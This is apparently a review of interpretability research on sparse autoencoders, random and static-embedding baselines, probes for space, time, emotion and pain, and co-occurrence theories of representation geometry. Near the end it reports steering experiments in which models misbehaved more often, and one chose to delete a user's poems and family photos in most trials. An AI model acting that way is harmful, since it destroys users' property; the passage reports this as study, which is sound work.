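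These scores vary in reliability. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 on automatic explanation, or 0.035 on probing with one latent. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether deleting the latents tied to one class, such as one profession, harms only the probe for that class. At one common setting, this score got worse as the SAE's training went on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that it has also been higher for SAEs on a random transformer than on a trained one. However, the score is relative to each model's own probe accuracy, which was much lower for the random model.

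*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus and the explaining model together caused more variation in automatic explanation scores than the SAE's architecture did.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

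- the trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model's own starting weights, before any training
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

They trained SAEs on layers throughout each model, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and judge explanations of the latents. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and all three randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

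Reconstruction scores also did not clearly separate the trained and randomised networks. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than the network with its original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because redrawing preserved the scale of the trained weights.

The noise control shows that the explanation procedure does not give high scores to everything. The control had trained weights but no consistent embedding for any token, and its latents were almost impossible to explain. The randomised networks were untrained except, in some cases, for their embeddings, but they represented each token consistently, and their latents scored well. This suggests that the score depends more on consistent inputs than on training.

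One measure did separate the cases. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and worked out the share pᵢ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token i. They then calculated the entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent active only on the word "small" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In randomised networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

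The difference is visible in their published examples, where each of the nine latents from the randomised networks was active on a single token in its top passages. One was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Another responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The explaining model often described these latents as something more abstract. For example, it described a latent for the token "Stark", which occurred in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as covering people or entities with authority over something.

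The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract. The control's latents were active on many unrelated tokens, and no description fitted them. Only trained networks produced latents that were both spread over many tokens and well explained, so a test for learned latents needs both entropy and the explanation score. Averaging the explanation score over all latents hides the difference, because it mixes these latents with the many that detect a single token.

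SAE researchers made a similar point in reply. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain automatically, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a judge to apply. Another blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that latents from random networks would prove much worse on inspection. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They argue that a high average explanation score is not evidence that SAEs find anything learned in trained networks, but they do not claim that SAEs fail to do so.

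Single-token latents are also common in trained networks. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that the single-token ones were concentrated in the first layer. A neutral baseline for an SAE should therefore include them, just as a neutral baseline for GC content has to include GC-biased gene conversion (gBGC).

### How a random network can have sparse structure

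SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for why a random network might also have this structure. The input may already have it and random layers preserve it, or random layers may create or strengthen it.

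Preservation follows from simple algebra. Suppose z is a long list of feature strengths, most of them near zero, and a matrix D squeezes it into a shorter vector x, with a little noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W leaves the sparse list z unchanged, and each feature still has its own direction, which is now a column of WD instead of D. An SAE could in principle find these new directions even though W is random.

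Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which the algebra leaves out. Heap and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and trained SAEs on the data before and after passing it through a small random network. For comparison, they did the same with data drawn from a normal distribution, which contained no sparse features.

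The data with sparse features were much easier to describe with a few latents than the Gaussian data, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network. The network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input, so it must have added some of the sparsity.

They then tested real word vectors from two sources: GloVe, which is a set of static word embeddings, and the embeddings of Pythia models. The GloVe vectors differed less from bell-curve noise than the artificial data had. SAEs could describe both kinds of word vector more sparsely after a random network had processed them. The experiments therefore support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which one matters more in large randomised transformers.

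### Cases where training made a clear difference

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already made a comparison with random weights in 2023, when they trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and on a copy with shuffled weights. The copy produced many single-token latents. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. Automatic explanation scores also differed between the two networks. This fits the later results for Pythia, where the gap was largest for the smallest models.

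The clearest difference comes from board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied eight-layer language models trained only on lists of moves in chess or Othello. Earlier work had shown that a linear probe could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations, although the training data contained no board positions.

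Karvonen and colleagues used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the accuracy of these detectors. Board reconstruction, the stricter score, uses only latents that were right at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games, and measures how well they recover the board in another 1,000. A perfect score is 1 on both.

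| Game and score | SAE on randomised network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Random networks may have done well on language and badly on chess because, as Heap and colleagues suggest, language is sparse in a way that matches its meaning. A rare concept often has its own rare word, so a latent that detects the word seems to have found the concept. A chess position has no such word. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there twenty moves later depends on the moves played since.

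The scoring method also matters. Karvonen and colleagues chose which facts about the board to look for before examining any latent, whereas automatic explanation describes whatever a latent happens to do. A latent for the token "Stark" can earn a high explanation score, but it would be useless for answering a question chosen beforehand.

The board result is also less likely than many other patterns to be a by-product of training, because which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are. But the result does not show that the network uses these particular latents. Linear probes recovered the board better than the SAEs did, which suggests that the SAEs missed some of the information.

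*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models, although it looked for features in single coordinates of the activations, without an SAE. It tested 175 candidate features in randomised versions of three models. None passed the paper's threshold in two of the models, and 11 passed in the third. The average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the randomised models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the randomised models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random initialisation per model, so it did not measure how much these scores vary between initialisations.

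Another approach examines what a layer does to its input. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use SAE latents to describe the input and output of part of a network, and measure how much each output latent would change if each input latent rose slightly. They train the SAEs to make as many of these effects as possible close to zero, which works better on trained language models than on randomised ones. Merely preserving each token's identity would not produce this difference, so it is better evidence that training changed the network's calculations. It does not show that sparsity helped the network, since the optimiser or weight decay could in principle have produced the sparsity.

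### Randomising the SAE instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted either the SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or its decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
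- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. In their summary, the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automatic explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives their averages over three seeds for one type of SAE, with about 160 latents active at a time.

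| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but scored six points lower on probing. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers in two models. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing, and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other comparisons. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but many of the gaps are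 small given that the baselines are partly random.

### Whether the frozen baselines are fair

A baseline should remove whatever the score is supposed to detect. Automatic explanation and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder at random directions still lets the encoder learn when each latent is active, so good scores from these SAEs do not show that random latents are easy to interpret.

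The frozen encoder is a better test for these two scores, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automatic explanation, whereas the average for fully trained SAEs was 0.90. On probing it scored 0.64, closer to the trained SAE's 0.72 than to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Finding a single latent that predicts whether a review is positive is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated sentiment.

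The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction, but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent restricted in this way has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but an editing test may not need an exact match. Tightening the restriction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, reduced the editing score to 0.68. Freezing the directions completely reduced it to about 0.55, little better than an edit that does nothing. At this layer, learning the directions clearly helped with editing.

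In the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, which left the baselines almost no room to do worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore treats layer 12 as the informative comparison. The review also describes an earlier test that separated frozen from trained decoders more clearly. A model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". When researchers tried to control the answer by changing a few latents, SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than those with trained decoders.

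### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so they could in principle have recovered every feature.

In one version, all features were equally common. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth type, TopK, uses the same number of latents for every data point and recovered 99.9% of the features.

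In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data and still miss most of the features.

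Frequency cannot explain the failure in the case where all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary offers so many combinations that the encoder can usually find a good approximation, even if the individual directions are wrong. TopK recovered features best both on their data, which lacked the correlations between features that real networks have, and on a separate benchmark that includes such correlations. It had no comparable advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were competitive with the trained one.

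### What the two designs test

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained networks, so their comparison bears on whether the structure an SAE finds comes from the network's training. A single-token latent found in a random network may describe that network correctly, because the network does preserve information about tokens, but it would be a mistake to attribute the latent to the network's training.

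Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, applying partly random SAEs to a fully trained network, whose activations may contain a great deal of learned information. If such an SAE can recover this information almost as well as a trained one, the trained SAE's score is little reason to believe that its latents are the network's own units, but it does not suggest that the network has learned nothing.

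*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows how the two questions can have different answers. The paper used an SAE to detect a change that fine-tuning had made to a model's activations, and the change was far larger than the usual variation between training runs. But a dictionary of random directions detected the change just as easily. The effect of fine-tuning was real, but the paper concluded that it was not evidence about SAE latents and rejected the label "SAE signature". The paper tested only one random dictionary.

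### Do the same latents return?

If a latent reflects the network and not the SAE's random starting point, it should reappear when someone retrains the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

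Removing the stable latents, those that came back, raised the model's loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset the lower activity of the unstable latents. Substrings, or fragments of words, came up in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable latents also received 4.5 times as many perfect scores for automatic explanation as unstable ones.

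These results also count against Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to random directions. They based this on the observation that an SAE's directions were still close to their random starting values after 10% of training. But if two SAEs both moved towards the same feature f while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with unrelated starting directions r₁ and r₂, their directions would be 0.8r₁ + 0.6f and 0.8r₂ + 0.6f, which have a similarity of only about 0.36. Most latents in GPT-2 reached 0.7, so those SAEs must have moved further. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, which may account for the disagreement.

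A latent that doesn't reappear when an SAE is trained with a different random seed is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lay in roughly the same low-dimensional part of the activation space, though their individual directions differed. The network may have real structure in that region that an SAE can divide up in several equally good ways, with the seed determining which latents it learns.

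Latents from different SAEs can have matching directions but different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether deleting a latent has the same effect on an image-processing network as deleting its counterpart from another SAE. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. With randomly assigned counterparts, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Matched pairs passed far more often than random ones, but in one setting nearly nine out of ten failed.

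## How much of a model's map of concepts is already in word statistics?

When a language model arranges cities as on a map or historical figures along a timeline, the arrangement may be a side effect of word statistics. Comparing the model with a randomised network cannot test this explanation, because random weights contain no information about which words occur together. A better baseline is static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it.

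### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. From these activations, they used linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. For names not used to fit the probes, the largest model's R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Non-linear probes were barely more accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn real representations of space and time, which they called basic ingredients of a world model.

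They also described how such a probe could mislead. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country that marks only whether a place is in that country. A probe could multiply each direction by its country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The model would then represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates used to fit it.

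To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect map 0. For the largest model, the average score worsened from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. Left-out countries tended to land in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents position. It is weak partly because the country's neighbours stayed in the data. If Norway is left out, a probe could still put Norwegian towns near Sweden because Norwegian and Swedish place names occur in similar texts.

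### The same probes on static word embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with three public sets of static embeddings instead of Llama-2's activations. The vector for a name such as "Caspian Sea" was the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea". The places, people, type of probe and split between training and test names were the same, except that the analysis left out names in which no word had a vector.

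| Source of the vectors | R², places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Static embeddings thus account for about half the variation in both properties. This agrees with the earlier test on a small Pythia model, whose input embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for places. But Llama-2 clearly does better. Even the small version accounts for 88% of the variation in location, compared with 59% for the best static embeddings.

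To find out what a probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for common words whose similarity to a place's name rises or falls with the place's coordinates. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while names of western places were closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". The strongest of these correlations was only about 0.45, but a probe can combine many weak correlations.

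Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gives two towns called Springfield the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The next table covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
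|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and close more than half of the gap between averaged words and Llama-2. On years of death, they nearly match Llama-2. They compare less well by median error. For places, their median error is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's, and they close only about a fifth of the gap between averaged words and Llama-2. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia presumably makes a few very large errors but is usually much closer than the article vectors.

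The article vectors also have two advantages, which Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which Springfield is meant. Both the vectors and the list of places come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison with Llama-2.

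### Is the advantage only coarse sorting?

According to Barenholtz, most of Llama-2's advantage over GloVe lies in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting each place's position as the average for places in its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century of a person's death would give an R² of 1.00. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with the Llama-2 probe, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, neither model's correlation exceeded 0.12.

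Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If 96% of the variation in latitude lies between countries, almost any gain in R² has to come from differences between countries, whatever the model represents. The century figures are even less informative, because the people in the data died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, and a representation that put them in order to the nearest century would be a good timeline.

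Barenholtz's own data also suggest that Llama-2 contains more detail than the first probe found. He removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe mostly fitted differences between countries, which probably hid this information. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of Llama-2's ordering of places within countries can't be linearly predicted from GloVe. The same procedure found almost no ordering of people within centuries.

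Another of Barenholtz's tests supports his interpretation. He left whole continents out of the probe's training data, so that a place's near neighbours were mostly missing too. Probes on every set of vectors, including Llama-2's activations, then did worse than guessing the average position of the left-out places. If the model had a single coordinate system for the whole world that a linear probe could find from four continents, the probe should have worked on the fifth. When he left out whole periods, probes on the two language models did slightly better than guessing the average year (R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2), while probes on the static vectors all did worse. The language models may contain a faint timeline that the static vectors lack.

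A high decoding score is compatible with both explanations, much as a region's GC content was compatible with both selection and biased repair. Barenholtz recommends tests for which the two explanations predict different results, such as tests using items whose described location differs from what their names suggest. A prompt could, for example, describe a fictional town with a Spanish name on the coast of Norway. Averaged word vectors for the name would place the town in Spain or Latin America, whereas a model that tracks location should place it in Norway.

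### Emotion and pain

Barenholtz also reran two studies of states that a language model might represent, or even have. In the first, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 encode broad concepts of emotions. They had Claude write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the activations would reflect the concept and not the word.

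The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written to the same instructions about 12 emotions. Averaged static vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and identified the correct emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by chance. Even directions made only from the vectors of the emotion words reached 0.75 to 0.80. A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still be full of words that tend to occur near it, so the ban on naming the emotion does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. How much better Claude would do is unknown, because nobody ran it on the same stories.

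In the second study, *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about painful situations, such as a knife slicing into a finger, and 100 about other things, including unpleasant or frightening ones such as footsteps getting closer. In each of 25 language models, they subtracted the average activation for the other sentences from the average for the pain sentences, then removed from the difference the main directions in which the other sentences varied. They called the resulting direction the pain axis. It separated pain sentences from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model, when tested on sentences that had not been used to build it.

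The same method scored 0.85 to 0.88 with static embeddings, compared with 0.73 for the best simple keyword baseline. The pain axis of every language model could tell pain from intense positive experiences, but static embeddings were much worse at this (0.66 to 0.71).

Tagliabue and colleagues also argued that the pain axis is specific to pain, because its cosine similarity with a fear direction was only 0.12. They later found that the similarity rose to 0.58 when they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences. The original comparison sentences for pain had included frightening ones, so subtracting them removed much of what pain and fear share. Static embeddings give almost the same pattern, with similarities of −0.01 to 0.05 under the first method and 0.54 to 0.61 under the second. Neither the 0.12 nor the 0.58 is therefore good evidence about what language models in particular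 have learned.

Tagliabue and colleagues responded to the static-embedding test in an October 2026 revision, with a comparison that static embeddings fail. They used 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, and in others the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than the user's suffering did. With four sets of static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. They also rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, as in "I'm an idiot". The rewritten versions scored only about half as far above neutral conversations as the originals, although the words were nearly the same.

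This is good evidence that the pain axis responds to more than vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the axis concerns the model's own pain, because Tagliabue and colleagues recorded the activations just as the model was about to reply. People often answer an insult with hurt or anger, and a friend's grief with sympathy. A model trained to predict what people write must distinguish these cases, so the pain axis might track how the next speaker is likely to feel, whoever that is. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that their main test cannot separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's. An average of static vectors ignores word order and who is speaking to whom, so it cannot test whether the axis tracks the next speaker's feelings either.

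These comparisons all concern what a probe can read, and Barenholtz does not dispute the evidence from interventions. By changing the activity of a single neuron in Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on what emotions language models might have, reports that adding emotion directions to Claude's activations changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. Tagliabue and colleagues tested a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model that had to press either a button that deleted the user's poems and family photos or one that did nothing. The model chose deletion in 75% of trials when they added the pain axis to its activations, in 13% when they added random directions of the same length, and never when they added no direction. Static embeddings have no behaviour to change, so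 they provide no baseline for these results.

### Why word counts produce circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why counts of neighbouring words contain something like a map of concepts. Their theory covers several findings about language models' representations: months lie on a circle, years and numbers lie along a curve, and linear probes can recover the coordinates of places.

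Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. The theory uses the score

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that Word2Vec and similar methods in effect calculate the main eigenvectors of the table of these scores. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embeddings, and a word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

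The key assumption is that the score for two words depends only on the distance between the things they name. March and April would then have the same score as August and September. Karkada and colleagues found that this assumption describes real text well for months and years, and that scores fall roughly exponentially with distance.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season:

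| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number returning to the front. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sines and cosines. Here they are

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2
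- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0

Multiplying the second list by the table leaves it unchanged. The row for spring gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, the row for summer gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two rows give −1 and 0.

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it does not distinguish them, and the last has eigenvalue 0 and drops out. That leaves the two with eigenvalue 1. After scaling each to length one, the seasons have these coordinates:

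spring (0.71, 0), summer (0, 0.71), autumn (−0.71, 0), winter (0, −0.71)

These are four equally spaced points on a circle, in the order of the year. The two eigenvalues have to be equal because the table treats every season alike. If one were larger, the circle would become an ellipse and some seasons would lie further from the centre than others. The calculation does not use a calendar or any task that needs one.

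With twelve months there are more waves, some of which go up and down several times a year. When scores fall off exponentially with distance, the slower waves have the larger eigenvalues, so the first two coordinates again form a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open curve. The slowest wave rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so a linear probe can use it to estimate dates. Faster waves add detail, and Karkada and colleagues proved that the error of the best linear probe shrinks as it uses more waves. A similar argument works for places, in two dimensions. The researchers compared its predictions for 48 US states with word embeddings and with a language model's activations, and found good agreement.

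If this theory is right, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes should have worked to some extent on any system that encodes which words occur together. But the proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models show the same shapes, which makes a common cause likely but does not establish it, and language models also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became closer to a circle from layer to layer. Their theory does not explain this change.

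### Removing the evidence from the text

If the circle of months comes from how often months occur together, one would expect it to disappear without those counts. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a table of 25,000 words from Wikipedia by deleting the scores for every pair of months. The embeddings still put the months on a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of this analysis.)

The reason is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Two months that share such neighbours end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of deletions matters less as the number of seasonal words grows. Pairs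 of months account for only 144 entries of the table, while the pattern is spread over all the entries for seasonal words.

This robustness complicates an experiment suggested earlier for the map of cities, in which one copy of a model trains on text without the passages where location helps to predict the next word. The map might still form because thousands of words for food, weather and languages vary with location in the remaining text. That would count against the claim that the model learned the map from explicit statements about distance or direction, but it would not show that the model had learned more than word statistics.

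Networks could still use the circle, even if that use is not why it formed. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such shapes in calculations, for instance to work out which month comes five months after November.

### Concept hierarchies

The same reasoning applies to categories. Owls are birds and birds are animals, and language models seem to represent such hierarchies in an orderly way. Park and colleagues had explained this arrangement by its usefulness. If the direction that separates birds from other animals is perpendicular to the direction for animals in general, a model can change "bird" to "fish" without affecting whether it is talking about an animal.

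Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same arrangement from word counts. They assume that words closer together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, occur together more often, and they confirm that this holds on average. A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other member of their kingdom, and 0.2 with the members of the other one. The eigenvectors are then

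- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.1
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.5

The first treats all four alike, the second separates plants from animals, and the rest make the finer splits within each group. Nava and Wyart proved that larger trees follow the same order from coarse to fine. They found the predicted pattern in Word2Vec and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B model uses to score possible next tokens. In both, the agreement was well above the level they got after shuffling the words.

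They also repeated Park and colleagues' main test on vectors calculated from their co-occurrence formula alone. The step from a general concept to a more specific one was almost perpendicular to the general concept, as it is in Gemma. They conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second half of that sentence goes further than their evidence. They showed that word counts suffice to produce the pattern, so the pattern is not evidence for Park and colleagues' explanation. But training could still have strengthened the pattern because it was useful.

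### Symbol grounding

Some of what language models learn seems to go beyond counts of word pairs. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a model connects a word with the thing it refers to. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn the connection between "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the spoken word "book".

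Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns. A note might mention that a child asked for a new book, after which the child says "I love this", and the model predicts the next word. They measured how much more probable the spoken word "book" was after this note than after the same note with a toy or another object in place of the book:

gain = log P("book" after a note about a book) − log P("book" after a note about something else)

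In transformers, the gain grew throughout training. To see whether word counts explained it, Wu and colleagues counted how often the two tokens for each noun had appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. They then used R² to measure how well these counts predicted which nouns had the largest gains. The R² rose sharply at first but later fell, while the gain kept growing. By contrast, LSTMs, an older type of network, had a rising R² and hardly any gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers begin with simple co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

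R² may instead have fallen because the model had learned the connection for nearly all the nouns, including the rarer ones, which left few differences for the counts to predict. This could happen even if the model learned them all from co-occurrence. Wu and colleagues' counts are also a weak baseline because they include only direct pairs, and the experiment with the months showed that two words can become associated through shared neighbours. A stricter test would predict the missing word from the average of static vectors for the words in the note.

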